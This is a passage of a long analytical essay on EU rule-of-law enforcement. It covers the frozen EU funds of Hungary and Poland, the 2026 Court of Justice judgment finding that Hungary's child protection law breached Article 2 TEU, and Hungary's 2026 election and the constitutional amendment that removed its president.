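In September 2022 the Commission proposed suspending 65 per cent of the funding for three Hungarian cohesion programmes, about €7.5 billion. Its main concerns were irregular public contracts, conflicts of interest and weak prosecution of corruption. Hungary offered 17 remedies, among them a new Integrity Authority to oversee EU spending. In view of the steps Hungary had already taken, the Council reduced the share to 55 per cent on 15 December and suspended €6.3 billion. It also barred new EU grants to the foundations that Orbán's government had put in charge of most of the country's universities, so students and researchers at those universities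 lost access to the Erasmus+ exchange programme and the Horizon Europe research fund.

The Council suspended commitments, the EU's term for promises to spend a certain amount from a particular year's budget. Under the regulation, a suspended commitment lapses two years after the year it belongs to, so Hungary lost the 2022 money at the end of 2024 and the 2023 money at the end of 2025. If the €6.3 billion is divided evenly over the six budget years from 2022 to 2027, each year's share is €1.05 billion, and losing two shares leaves €4.2 billion.

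Orbán could sit through nine Article 7 hearings without Hungary losing money, but under this expiry rule the country lost about €1 billion with each new year after 2024, and no later government could recover it. He still did not comply. The regulation also required Hungary to keep paying the people and firms to whom it had promised the funds, so that the state budget would bear the loss.

### The release of December 2023

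The Commission imposed the larger cohesion freeze because it had found fault with judicial independence, academic freedom, the treatment of asylum seekers and the "child protection" law, which restricts material about homosexuality. Hungary passed judicial reforms in May 2023, and on 13 December the Commission decided that Hungary had met the condition on the courts, which made about €10.2 billion available. On the same day, the Commission concluded under the Conditionality Regulation that the risk to the budget had not changed, so the €6.3 billion stayed frozen. The two findings did not strictly contradict each other, because the first concerned judges and the second mostly public contracts.

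The timing of the release attracted more suspicion, because EU leaders met the next day to decide whether to open membership talks with Ukraine. Orbán had threatened to veto the talks, but he left the room during the vote and the other 26 leaders approved them. Casert reported for the Associated Press, in *EU parliament opens a court case over the decision to release funds*, that members of the European Parliament from several groups called the release a bargaining chip. Parliament sued the Commission over the release in March 2024, in Case C-225/24.

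Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta advised the Court in February 2026 to annul the release. The judges often follow such opinions but are not bound by them. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-225/24* (2026), she found that the Commission had made money available before the reforms were in force or being applied, and had given no reason for departing from its own conditions. She also thought that it had not properly examined the independence of the Kúria, the choice of Constitutional Court judges or the obstacles Hungarian judges faced in referring questions to the Court of Justice.

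The Commission had also paid too little attention to new laws that might undo the reforms. The day before the release, Hungary's parliament had passed a Sovereignty Law creating an office to investigate groups with foreign funding. The Commission knew about the law and later took Hungary to court over it.

Her most useful point for future cases is that the Commission may choose which reforms to demand, but once it has chosen, it cannot accept an unfinished reform. A court can then check its decision as a matter of fact, and an ordinary error is enough to annul it. She added that the Commission, which had never published the decision, had to explain it to EU citizens as well as to Hungary because the money was public.

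According to eucrim's *AG* (2026), Ćapeta sided with the Commission on the alleged trade for Orbán's cooperation, finding too little evidence that it had misused its powers. Orbán's conduct fits either account. He let the membership talks go ahead, but at the same summit he vetoed €50 billion in aid to Ukraine and did not give way until February, so if the Commission had bought his consent, it received only part of what it wanted.

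The Court had not ruled by late August 2026, when eucrim's *Case C-225/24* still listed Ćapeta's opinion as the latest stage. Telex's *Commission's 2023 decision to unfreeze billions for Hungary should be 'annulled'* (2026) notes that a judgment against the Commission would not necessarily mean Hungary had to repay anything. Such a judgment would mainly affect how the Commission justifies its next release of funds.

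### Poland is paid on a promise

The Council approved Poland's recovery plan in June 2022 with milestones on the courts, including the abolition of the Disciplinary Chamber. Many legal scholars thought the milestones too weak, because Poland could meet them without obeying every judgment of the Court of Justice. Four European associations of judges sued the Council over the milestones. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, dismissed the case because the associations lacked standing, and they appealed.

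Law and Justice did not meet even these terms to the Commission's satisfaction. Donald Tusk's new coalition presented a plan for restoring the rule of law in February 2024, and on 29 February the Commission cleared the way for the whole sum, about €137 billion. It accepted that Poland had met two recovery fund milestones, on judicial independence and fraud controls, as well as the Charter condition for cohesion funds.

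Poland had not yet changed its laws on the courts when the Commission decided to release the money, so the Commission was relying on the new government's promises, as it did when it closed the Article 7 case three months later. *‘Unfreezing’ EU Funds at a Whim* describes the decision as a bet on the 2025 presidential election, which the Commission lost when Karol Nawrocki won. It also questions whether the decision was lawful, since the recovery fund's rules allow payment only for milestones that a state has already met.

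The Commission's position was slightly more reasonable than this suggests. Poland's new government had stopped disciplining judges for their rulings and had applied to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget. Withholding the money would have punished the government for its opponents' vetoes. But the Commission could have paid in stages as the laws passed. By paying at once, it gave up its best way to pressure the president, who would otherwise have had to explain to voters why his veto was costing them money.

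### The money returns to Hungary

The new Hungarian government got stricter terms. Péter Magyar and Ursula von der Leyen announced a deal on 29 May 2026, about three weeks after he took office. It covered €10 billion from the recovery fund, the remaining €4.2 billion under the Conditionality Regulation and another €2.2 billion in cohesion funds. Hungary would be paid only after its parliament passed the necessary laws, as Freund (2026), a German Green member of the European Parliament, pointed out at the time. Hungary had until 31 August to pass the laws required for the recovery fund, or it would lose the €10 billion.

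Hungary said that its old recovery plan was no longer achievable and submitted a new one in June, with 27 "super-milestones", the reforms on which payment mainly depended. The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Decision amending the Implementing Decision of 15 December 2022* (2026) describes reforms that would give the Integrity Authority wide powers to step in when other Hungarian bodies failed to act against corruption, and would let people ask a court to review a prosecutor's decision to drop certain corruption cases. Hungary also promised to apply to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office and to phase out the foundations that ran its universities.

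The plan's judicial reforms address the problems that András Baka had described to parliament in 2011. The National Judicial Council, most of whose members are judges elected by their colleagues, would give binding opinions on who was suitable to head the courts' central administration or the Kúria, and on the transfer of judges. Constitutional Court members could no longer move to the Kúria without going through the normal application process. A public authority that lost in the ordinary courts could no longer challenge the final judgment before the Constitutional Court.

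The Hungarian government says it amended more than 100 laws within a few months (Xinhua, *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds*, 2026). On 23 September, von der Leyen announced that the Commission would propose releasing the €4.2 billion (Euronews, *Von der Leyen says Hungary 'strengthened rule of law'*, 2026). The Council agreed on 13 October and also restored Hungary's access to Erasmus+ and Horizon Europe (Euronews, *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn*, 2026). On 20 November, the Commission found that Hungary had met all but one of the conditions for the recovery money. Sources told Euronews that the penalty for the unmet condition would be "minimal" (*EU Commission partially clears Hungary’s €10bn recovery fund payment*, 2026).

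Freund visited Budapest with two other members of the European Parliament before the Council's decision. In *Ungarn erfüllt Bedingungen für Freigabe von EU-Milliarden* (2026) he agreed that the reforms largely met the conditions, but he thought the Commission should have waited to see them work in practice. The European prosecutor, for example, is unlikely to start investigating in Hungary before mid-2027. Ćapeta's opinion supports him, since she said reforms must be in effective use before the Commission pays.

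### Whether the money worked

Orbán's government did change some laws to get the money. It created the Integrity Authority in 2022 and strengthened the National Judicial Council in 2023, though it had shown no wish to do either before. Critics doubted that these reforms would achieve much. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee objected to the judicial changes, and the Commission still considered the EU budget at risk at the end of 2023.

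Orbán refused to go further, keeping Hungary out of the European Public Prosecutor's Office and leaving the university foundations in place. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission defends firmness of conditionality mechanism for Hungary*, the Commission still reported failures on academic freedom, asylum and other fundamental rights. Orbán's refusals follow the pattern of the court cases, in which both countries conceded what they could do without. An independent prosecutor investigating the misuse of EU funds might have pursued the businessmen who had grown rich on state contracts under Fidesz, so joining the office could have hurt the party more than losing the frozen billions.

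Hungary passed far more laws to meet the conditions for the frozen funds in the summer of 2026 than in the previous three years. But Magyar had campaigned against corruption and wanted most of these reforms anyway, so the money and the August deadline probably affected their speed and detail more than their direction.

The new government's record on demands it had little wish to meet is a better test. In April 2026, according to Lobina and Martínez (2026), €700 million in cohesion funds depended on Hungary restoring the rights of gay and transgender people. Six months later, Freund wrote that Hungary was still not carrying out the Court of Justice's judgments on those rights or on asylum. Both subjects are sensitive for a party that won over many former Fidesz voters. Withholding money seems to have had limited influence on either government when compliance threatened its support at home.

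A government can also hold out longer if it finds money elsewhere. Hungary borrowed €1 billion from Chinese banks in 2024, and a state with a large income from AI companies might barely be affected by the loss of EU funds. Hungary had no such income, and its economy shrank slightly in 2023 and barely grew in 2024. The freeze contributed to this, along with high inflation and weak demand from Germany.

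### Whom voters blame

Withholding money from a country can influence its government indirectly, through voters, who may turn against the government or rally behind it. The political scientists Bernd Schlipphak and Oliver Treib warned in 2017 that a government accused by the EU could blame Brussels and present itself as the nation's defender, a fear that Austria's experience in 2000 had made common. On this view, an outside penalty strengthens the government it is meant to restrain, particularly when the ruling party controls much of the media, as Fidesz did.

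The elections since then do not suggest a strong effect of this kind. When Poland voted in October 2023, the EU had been withholding the recovery money for more than two years. Tusk promised to get it released, and *‘Unfreezing’ EU Funds at a Whim* describes this as arguably one of the decisive factors in his coalition's victory. Law and Justice was still the largest party, with 35 per cent of the vote, so many of its supporters either did not blame it for the loss of the money or did not mind. In Hungary, Magyar made "bringing home" the EU funds one of his main promises, and he won in 2026, after the funds had been frozen for more than three years.

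Neither result shows how many people changed their vote because of the money. Polish voters were also angry about a near-total ban on abortion, and Hungarian voters about inflation and a scandal over a presidential pardon in a child abuse case. In both countries the opposition might have won without the freeze. The elections do show that a long and costly dispute with Brussels does not necessarily save a government, even one with powerful state media.

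The frozen funds gave the opposition a simple argument in both countries. Few people follow disputes over who appoints the president of the Kúria, but a missing €16 billion is easy to understand, especially if a credible challenger says he can get it back. After the deal in May, Magyar said that three weeks had been enough to do what Orbán had failed to do in three years. Hungary's opposition could not use the Conditionality Regulation in the same way in 2022, because the Commission waited until after the election to invoke it.

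### Charges of blackmail

Orbán's government called the freeze political blackmail, saying that Brussels was using money to force Hungary to change its policies on migration and the family, and perhaps its government. Two months before the 2026 election, The European Conservative's *EU Court Says Hungary Funds Were Unlawfully Released in 2023* linked Ćapeta's opinion to a campaign of pressure on Hungary. The headline was wrong, because the Court had not ruled. Parliament had brought the case two years earlier, and the opinion criticised the Commission for being too generous to Orbán.

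The EU's general reply is that membership does not entitle a state to unconditional funding. Taxpayers in other countries provide the money, and they may reasonably ask for honest accounts and independent judges. Hungary and Poland voted against the Conditionality Regulation, but they accepted the budget and recovery fund that came with it. This reply is strong for public contracts and the prosecution of fraud, but weaker for the child protection law, which is only loosely connected to how Hungary spends money on roads. The EU has to justify that part of the freeze by the principle that states must respect the Charter when they use EU funds.

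Orbán's opponents, by contrast, accused him of blackmailing the EU. In December 2022, the Council reduced the suspension to €6.3 billion as part of a bargain in which Hungary dropped its vetoes on an €18 billion loan to Ukraine and on a minimum tax for large companies. The EU unblocked the €10.2 billion a year later. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that the EU planned to unlock €550 million to secure Hungary's support for sanctions on Russian energy. Orbán always denied linking such matters, and in May 2026 Magyar denied that the new deal depended on his position on Ukraine's EU membership.

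Qualified majority voting formally removed Hungary's veto over its own punishment, but Hungary kept its veto over foreign policy and taxation, and could trade that for money. Such a bargain is hard to prove and often hard to condemn, as when Ukraine urgently needed aid that Hungary could block. But a government under sanction still learned that it could gain more by obstructing other business than by reforming.

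The two early releases also complicate the charge that the Commission simply favours its allies. It released money to the government of Tusk, an ally, before he had changed the law, but also to that of Orbán, an opponent, before his reforms were working. Both times it had a political reason to pay and, in practice, wide freedom to say that the state had done enough. Requiring it to publish such decisions, with reasons, would answer critics on both sides. *‘Unfreezing’ EU Funds at a Whim* goes further and proposes letting civil society groups challenge the decisions in court.

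### The rules proposed for 2028–2034

In July 2025, the Commission proposed a new seven-year budget of nearly €2 trillion. Each member state would have a single national plan covering cohesion and farm spending, and the EU would pay as the state reached agreed milestones, much as it did under the recovery fund. Respect for the Charter and the rule of law would be a condition for every plan. The Conditionality Regulation would remain in force and still cover the whole budget.

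The change would put more money at risk, because the current enabling conditions do not apply to farm subsidies. It would also make the threat cruder. Farmers in Hungary and Poland depend heavily on EU payments, and their governments could convince them more easily than they could convince motorway builders that Brussels was punishing ordinary people. The Commission might then hesitate to act at all.

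Combining the funds would also give the Commission more power, and its record in December 2023 and February 2024 is a reason for caution. An expiry rule like the one in the Conditionality Regulation would help, since money that lapses on a fixed date is harder to save for a later bargain. Clear tests set in advance would also help if the Court adopts Ćapeta's view that the Commission must apply its own conditions strictly.

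Parliament and a qualified majority of governments can pass the detailed rules for the national plans. But every government, including any that expects to lose money under those rules, must agree to the overall budget. Hungary and Poland used their veto over the budget in 2020 to delay the Conditionality Regulation for more than a year.

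## The 2026 judgment on the EU's founding values

On 21 April 2026, in Case C-769/22, the Court of Justice found for the first time that a member state had infringed Article 2 of the EU Treaty itself, which lists the Union's founding values, including democracy. The Court does not need governments' votes to rule against a member state, but in earlier cases it needed a more specific EU rule. It could defend Hungary's data protection commissioner because a directive covered his post, and Poland's judges because Article 19 of the Treaty covers courts. No such rule obviously covers a national election law or the repeal of a term limit.

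### The law and the four groups of breaches

The case concerned the child protection law over which the Commission had also frozen funds. Hungary's parliament passed it in June 2021 under a title referring to stricter measures against paedophiles. The law amended existing laws on child protection, advertising, the media and schools to restrict what minors could see about homosexuality and gender identity. Television stations, for example, could show programmes on these subjects only between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m.

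The European Commission sued in December 2022. Sixteen member states and the European Parliament supported it, more than in any previous infringement action, according to Río Santos (2026), in *Making Article 2 TEU Justiciable*. The case went to the Full Court, which hears only cases of exceptional importance, and the Commission won on every point. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Values of the European Union* (2026) sorts the breaches into four groups:

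- the freedom to provide services, under the treaties and three directives
- rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, namely non-discrimination, private life, freedom of expression and human dignity
- the values in Article 2
- data protection, because the law let people see the records of sex offenders on little more than their own word that they needed to

The Charter binds member states only when they are implementing EU law. The Commission therefore began with the rules on services, which brought broadcasters, advertisers and paid teachers within EU law and so made the Charter applicable.

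Hungary said the law protected children and the right of parents to educate them according to their convictions. The Court accepted that a state may decide what is unsuitable for minors. But the law treated any portrayal of gay or transgender people as harmful, whatever the programme contained, and it took the choice away from parents. In the Court's view, the law violated the essence of the ban on discrimination, so no aim could justify it.

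### "Manifest and particularly serious"

Hungary also argued that only the Article 7 procedure could enforce the values in Article 2. The Court answered that it has jurisdiction over all of the treaties unless they provide otherwise, and that they make no exception for Article 2.

The Court then held that only "manifest and particularly serious" breaches of one or more values infringe Article 2, and that a violation of several Charter rights is at most an indication of such a breach. Hungary's law met this test because it was "a coordinated series of discriminatory measures" that stigmatised a minority. The law's title worsened the stigma by associating gay and transgender people with paedophiles.

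The Court applied the test in four paragraphs of its 621-paragraph judgment and did not explain how to measure seriousness. Lena Kaiser, who broadly supports the outcome, objects to this in Verfassungsblog's *Heavy Artillery, Light Reasoning* (2026). Lucia Serena Rossi, a former judge of the Court, proposes three conditions in SIEPS's *The Autonomous Role of Article 2 TEU*: the state must have clearly gone backwards, on a significant scale, and with a significant impact on society. Later judgments may not adopt these conditions.

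### The national-identity defence

Article 4 of the EU Treaty requires the Union to respect its members' national identities, and Hungary relied on it. A government defending a constitutional amendment would probably rely on it too, because the article mentions constitutional structures.

The Court left states some latitude in how they put the values into practice, but held that the obligations are the same in every country. Article 4 protects only views of national identity consistent with Article 2, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest April 2026* (2026). The Court did not weigh Hungary's identity against the harm the law did. Some scholars object that this makes a country's constitutional identity depend on the EU's, as Martín Rodríguez (2026) reports in *La historia interminable de los valores europeos*. Rossi replies that national constitutional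 courts still define that identity, and the Court of Justice decides only whether it can excuse a breach of EU law.

### From a statute to a constitutional amendment

The Court has held since 1970 that EU law takes precedence even over national constitutions. The Commission relied on this principle in November 2025, when it opened a case against Slovakia over a constitutional amendment that recognises only two genders. The amendment also lets the authorities decide how far EU law applies in Slovakia (Wahl, *Slovakia under the EU's Rule-of-Law Eye*, 2025). The Commission said that a state that amends its constitution "cannot circumvent" the fundamental principles of EU law (The Star, *EU opens case against Slovakia over constitutional change*, 2025).

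The precedence of EU law helps only where an EU rule conflicts with a constitutional amendment. Slovakia's amendment openly challenges EU law, but an amendment about who runs elections does not, so the Commission would need to find an EU rule that it breaks.

The Court supplied a possible rule in *Repubblika*, a 2021 case from Malta. A campaign group had challenged the prime minister's constitutional power over the appointment of judges. The Court let the system stand because a 2016 reform had improved on the rules in force when Malta joined the EU. But it also held that a state accepts the Union's values on joining and may not later reduce its protection of the rule of law. The 2026 judgment extends this principle, which lawyers call non-regression, to all the values in Article 2.

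The Commission can now also plead Article 2 on its own, even against a constitutional amendment that passed by the required majority. It still has to show that the amendment seriously breaches one of the EU's founding values.

Hungary almost provided a test in April 2025, when Fidesz amended the Fundamental Law while the case was pending. The amendment placed the protection of children above every other right except the right to life, which gave constitutional support to a ban on Pride marches that parliament had passed the month before. In *Hungary's anti-LGBTI law and EU values*, De Groot (2026) considers that the ban also breaches Article 2. But the Commission had sued over the 2021 statute, so the Court did not rule on the amendment.

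### Whether Article 2 can stand alone

The parts of Hungary's law that infringed Article 2 also broke other EU rules. The judgment therefore leaves open whether the Commission could win on Article 2 alone. This is important because many of the changes that entrench a ruling party concern matters outside EU law.

Armin von Bogdandy and Luke Dimitrios Spieker defend the judgment in *The Red Lines of European Society* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). Unlike Article 19 and the Charter, Article 2 has no wording that confines it to areas covered by EU law. They conclude that electoral law and the organisation of the state, long considered national matters, may now be subject to European standards.

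Martín Rodríguez agrees that the judgment permits this reading but thinks adopting it would be a mistake. An obligation without limits would extend the EU's powers without a treaty change, and it might encourage constitutional courts to declare EU rulings invalid, as Poland's did in 2021. He also considers such an obligation unnecessary, since a state could hardly violate a value that runs through all of EU law without also breaking a more specific rule.

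Rossi argues that Article 2 might apply outside the other areas of EU law only in extreme situations, such as a coup or a flagrant violation of electoral procedures. Even then, she would combine it with Article 49, which makes respect for the values a condition of joining the EU. The Court was cautious in a later case between Orbán and the news site 24.hu. The relevant EU legislation did not apply because of timing, and the Court held that Article 2 could not by itself make the Charter apply to the dispute.

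Article 10 of the EU Treaty may offer a way round the problem. It requires the governments represented in the Council to be democratically accountable to their parliaments or citizens. A government that rigs an election arguably breaks this rule, since its ministers then vote on laws for the whole Union. The Court could use Article 10 to protect elections much as it used Article 19 to protect judges, though that would be another bold reading of a short text.

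### Whether "democracy" is precise enough

The Court could draw on years of case law about the rule of law but had much less on some of the other values, as the title of European Law Blog's *One fattened, six starved?* (2022) suggests. It has applied the idea of democracy to elections where a specific right was at stake. In November 2024 it ruled against Czechia and Poland for barring citizens of other EU states from joining political parties, which put them at a disadvantage in the local and European elections that EU law entitles them to contest.

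National electoral systems are harder to judge because established democracies use very different ones. The Dutch system is almost perfectly proportional, France elects its deputies in single-member constituencies, and Greece has long given extra seats to the largest party. A new rule that favours large parties may be an attempt at capture or an ordinary effort to produce stable governments.

Whether a country can repeal a presidential term limit could depend on which of the Court's two tests applies. Italy does not limit how often its president can be re-elected, and France had no limit until 2008, so the absence of one is hardly a manifest breach of democracy. Under non-regression, however, a country that had such a limit when it joined might have to keep it. Martijn van den Brink, a legal scholar at Leiden, argues in Verfassungsblog's *A Constitutional Court without a Constitutional Compass*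 (2026) that the two tests are incompatible, because non-regression compares a country with its own past and the other test compares it with a common minimum. He would abandon non-regression, which he thinks leaves voters too little room to settle disagreements about values. His point is a good one, since non-regression taken literally would penalise the countries that joined with the strictest safeguards.

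### An election authority under party control

Suppose a party with two-thirds of the seats amends the constitution so that it alone appoints the election authority, which registers candidates, draws constituency boundaries and hears complaints. Because the vote is valid, a constitutional court that can review only procedure, like Hungary's, could not strike the amendment down. In August 2026, Hungary's court rejected challenges to two new amendments because the challenges concerned the amendments' content, according to Verfassungsblog.

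The Commission would do best to start with ordinary EU law. The same authority probably also runs European Parliament elections, which must be free and secret, and local elections, in which citizens of other member states can vote and stand. If the amendment endangered those elections, the Commission could invoke the Charter and then add Article 2, as it did against Hungary.

The government would answer that other democracies trust the executive to organise elections. In Germany, the interior ministry appoints the federal returning officer, and few people consider German elections unfair. The Commission could reply that this country had a balanced electoral authority when it joined the EU and has now given it up. That would be a strong argument under non-regression but might not show a manifest and particularly serious breach, especially before anyone had voted under the new system. The Commission's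 case would be much stronger if the party had also removed the right to appeal to a court and redrawn the constituencies in its favour, since the Court considered Hungary's measures together.

Like the ruling on Hungary's data protection commissioner, a judgment against the state would not by itself undo the amendment or remove the new officials. Rossi doubts that Article 2 is precise enough for national judges to apply directly, so they probably could not disregard the amendment on that basis alone. The Commission would therefore need an interim order suspending the amendment before the next election, like the one that restored Poland's Supreme Court judges in 2018.

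### Law or politics

Critics accuse the Court of giving itself a power that the treaties reserve for governments. The judges relied partly on a reference to obligations "subject to sanction" in notes from the convention that drafted the EU's failed constitution in 2003. Van den Brink points out that the notes referred to the Article 7 procedure and that the constitution never came into force. Martín Rodríguez adds that the notes show the drafters expected governments to use Article 7 even when a state was acting outside the scope of EU law. The drafters had therefore considered purely domestic breaches and intended a political remedy for them.

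Kaiser replies that the two procedures have different effects. A state can lose its vote under Article 7, while an infringement action establishes a particular breach and may lead to fines. The governments that wrote the current treaties could have made Article 7 the only remedy but did not. If they had, a state could ignore a binding obligation for as long as one ally protected it. This is the better argument on whether the Court may hear such cases, but it doesn't establish how far Article 2 extends into national constitutions.

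Other critics say that the values are too vague to be law. Van den Brink thinks the judges made a political choice and presented it as the plain meaning of the text. He had already criticised attempts to turn the values into legal doctrine in *Constitutionalism without principle* (2026). Ćapeta, who was also the advocate general in this case, had tried to answer the objection in her *Opinion of Advocate General Ćapeta* (2025). She argued that judges can recognise that a state has crossed a "red line" without fully defining the value at stake. This argument works well for a law that treats a minority as a danger to children, but less well for a case about an election authority, where the dispute would be about where to draw the line.

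Von Bogdandy and Spieker also defend the Court's legitimacy, noting that Hungary agreed to the appointment of every judge. But agreeing to a judge's appointment does not mean accepting everything the judge later decides. The support of 16 member states is stronger evidence of legitimacy, but those governments were opposing discrimination against a minority, and some might hesitate to let the same judges review their election laws.

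A few critics think the Court was too timid. Verfassungsblog's *A Hierarchy of Harms* (2026) objects that the high threshold gives priority to conspicuous wrongs and neglects the dignity of individuals. A party that captures a state through many small, technical changes could benefit from this priority.

Van den Brink calls the use of Article 2 "high risk, low gain", because the Hungarian law was already illegal on other grounds. He is right about this case, where the Article 2 finding added mainly a condemnation. Such a finding would add more in a case about political competition, but the Commission has held back in that area. Martín Rodríguez notes that it did not plead Article 2 against Hungary's 2023 Sovereignty Law on foreign-funded groups.

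### Nine days after the election

Hungarians voted Orbán's government out on 12 April 2026, nine days before the judgment. Hungary's parliament had passed the law almost five years earlier. The Commission took 18 months to sue, and the Court took another 40 to decide. Meanwhile, Fidesz won the 2022 election. At that pace, a party that took over an election authority could expect that authority to run at least one national election before the Court ruled.

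The delay also reduced the judgment's value for the other EU procedures. Rossi asks how the Council could deny a "clear risk" to the Union's values once the Court had found a manifest and particularly serious breach of them. Ministers held their last two hearings on Orbán's government after the Court had heard the case but before it ruled.

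## Hungary 2026: a new two-thirds majority removes the president

Hungarian voters ended sixteen years of Fidesz government on 12 April 2026. Péter Magyar's Tisza party won the two-thirds majority needed to amend the Fundamental Law on its own, and three months later it used that majority to remove the president of the republic. The outside bodies that had criticised Fidesz's amendments now had to judge similar methods used by a government that promised to restore the rule of law.

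### The election

Turnout reached 79.56 per cent, the highest since the transition to democracy. Three parties won seats, according to Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026) and bne IntelliNews' *Final Hungarian election results confirm supermajority for Tisza* (2026).

| Party | List votes | Share of list vote | Seats (of 199) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tisza | 3,385,890 | 53.2% | 141 |
| Fidesz and the Christian Democrats | 2,458,337 | 38.6% | 52 |
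| Our Homeland (radical right) | 358,372 | 5.6% | 6 |

Tisza took 96 of the 106 single-member constituencies, which is why 53 per cent of the vote gave it 71 per cent of the seats. Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, points out that the result was close to that of 2022, when Fidesz won 68 per cent of the seats with 54 per cent of the vote. Fidesz had designed an electoral system that magnified the largest party's lead, and in 2026 that system benefited Tisza just as much.

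The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly observed a Hungarian election for the first time since the country joined in 1990. Its rapporteur's report, *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary* (Hispán, 2026), describes an orderly election day and a real choice, but an unequal contest. The observers criticised the misuse of public resources, heavily skewed media and disinformation. The campaign also included AI-generated attacks on opponents. Only five parties ran national lists, the fewest since 1990, because most of the opposition had gathered behind Tisza. Fidesz's electoral rules probably encouraged this by punishing a divided opposition.

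The result is evidence that elections can still matter after a party has captured the constitution. It is weaker evidence that voters will reliably end capture, because Fidesz won three elections under its own rules before losing the fourth amid economic trouble and scandal.

A narrower defeat would also have left much of Fidesz's order in place. Tisza had 141 seats, eight more than it needed to change the Fundamental Law. With 132, it could have formed a government but not changed the Fundamental Law, and it would have faced a hostile president, as Donald Tusk's coalition does in Poland.

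### The Sixteenth and Seventeenth Amendments

Parliament passed the Sixteenth Amendment in June. It limits prime ministers to eight years in office, including years already served, so Orbán cannot return (*Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier*, 2026, by the Warsaw research institute OSW). The limit also applies to Magyar, who would have to leave by 2034.

The Seventeenth Amendment went much further. The government published a draft on 22 June, and parliament adopted the amendment on 13 July by 139 votes to 6, with Fidesz boycotting the session. *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments* (Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek, 2026) and *Hungarian MPs push through constitutional amendment removing President Tamas Sulyok* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) are the sources for the main changes below.

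| Subject | Under Fidesz | After the Seventeenth Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| President of the republic | Five-year term | President Tamás Sulyok's term ends at once. Parliament elects a successor to serve until a new constitution takes effect, for at most five years |
| Constitutional Court judges | Twelve-year terms and no age limit | Nine-year terms and retirement at 70 |
| President of the Constitutional Court | Parliament elects | The judges elect |
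| Review of tax and budget laws | Restricted | Unrestricted |
| Heads of the Kúria and the National Judicial Office | Nine-year terms | Six-year terms. Judges nominate up to three candidates and can start a recall |
| Members of parliament | No limit on service | Nobody may stand again after 12 years in total |
| Cardinal laws | Required on a very wide range of subjects | Required on fewer subjects |

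The amendment also created an authority to recover state assets that allegedly went to Fidesz's associates. Sulyok had left office by the beginning of August.

### Why Tisza wanted him out

Fidesz's majority had elected Sulyok, a former president of the Constitutional Court, in 2024, and his term would have run until 2029. A Hungarian president has few powers, but he can send a law to the Constitutional Court before signing it. Fidesz had chosen most of the court's judges, and Tisza feared that Sulyok and the judges would hold up its reforms.

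Delay could have made Hungary miss the 31 August deadline for €10 billion of EU recovery money. Fazekas and colleagues, three lawyers at the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, write that Tisza saw the two amendments partly as a way to gain access to frozen EU funds. The EU's deadline therefore probably contributed to the haste that other outsiders later criticised.

Tisza's manifesto had also promised to end Sulyok's term, as the constitutional lawyer Nóra Chronowski notes in Verfassungsblog's *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (2026), and Magyar repeated the promise during the campaign. Fidesz, by contrast, had not campaigned on a new constitution in 2010.

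Chronowski thinks Sulyok had forfeited his claim to stand above party politics. In spring 2025 he signed Fidesz's Fifteenth Amendment without comment, although it let a minister suspend a dual national's citizenship with no legal remedy. A year later, when his own job was in danger, he appealed to the Constitutional Court and the Venice Commission before the government had published a draft. Magyar also complained that Sulyok had kept quiet when Fidesz restricted the right of assembly and took Hungary out of the International Criminal Court. Chronowski concludes that removing him was acceptable as an exceptional step towards a new constitution.

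Her argument from precedent is weaker. She notes that the Fundamental Law already contained clauses ending the terms of particular officials, which Fidesz wrote to remove András Baka and the data protection commissioner. But the European courts found against Hungary in both cases, so these clauses are poor precedents. She replies that Fidesz used them to undermine the rule of law, whereas Tisza is restoring it, so her defence depends on the new majority's purpose.

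### Whether impeachment would have worked

Under Hungary's ordinary procedure for removing a president, one-fifth of MPs can propose impeachment, two-thirds must vote to begin it, and the Constitutional Court then decides whether the president intentionally broke the law. Amnesty International Hungary agreed that Sulyok was unfit for office but thought the government should have used this procedure, bne IntelliNews reports.

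The Hungarian Helsinki Committee, which had spent years documenting Fidesz's abuses, understood why the government did not go to court. Its *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026) argues that nobody could count on an impartial hearing from a court that Fidesz had filled. The court also had no deadline, so the country might have waited a long time to learn whether the president would stay in office.

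Magyar nevertheless threatened to start impeachment if Sulyok refused to sign the amendment within five days. The speaker of parliament would then have temporarily taken over the president's duties, including signing laws, so impeachment could have kept Sulyok from blocking legislation even if the court never removed him. The charge was a harder problem, because the government objected mostly to Sulyok's silence and partisanship, and neither is obviously an intentional breach of the law.

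Sulyok emphasized this in his request to the Venice Commission, *Question (and sub-questions) addressed to the European Commission for Democracy through Law* (2026). He argued that a president elected by parliament is accountable for breaking the law but not for being unpopular. The rules on electing and removing presidents had hardly changed since 1990, and no European body had found fault with them. He also quoted the Court of Justice's warning about "prior compliance" in the case of Hungary's data protection commissioner.

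His point about the election rules is sound, because Fidesz had rewritten the rules for many of its other appointees. His wider warning will also remain relevant after he leaves office. A president's term is longer than parliament's so that he need not depend on the current majority, and a future party with two-thirds of the seats can now cite 2026 as a precedent for ending that term early. Bence Rétvári, who leads the Christian Democrats in parliament, said the highest office in the country could now be lost "with a single sentence at any time".

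### Five days for comments

The government gave the public five days to comment on the draft. Hungarian law requires at least eight days for legislation, and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee reads this requirement as covering constitutional amendments too. The committee's lawyers asked for an extension to 3 July. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) warned on 25 June that the rushed changes could halt progress on the rule of law, and that the plans to remove the president and the head of the Constitutional Court lacked due process safeguards.

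The government also barely explained itself. The general part of its explanatory memorandum was one sentence long, and the draft justified Sulyok's removal by citing a "serious loss of public trust". The Hungarian Helsinki Committee wanted it to list what he had done or failed to do. Its lawyers argued that a detailed account would make it harder for a later majority to copy the method for worse ends. The government had three weeks between the draft and the vote, enough time to write a fuller explanation, but Fazekas and colleagues found only a vague reference to an extraordinary authorisation by the voters in the final version.

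### Judges over 70

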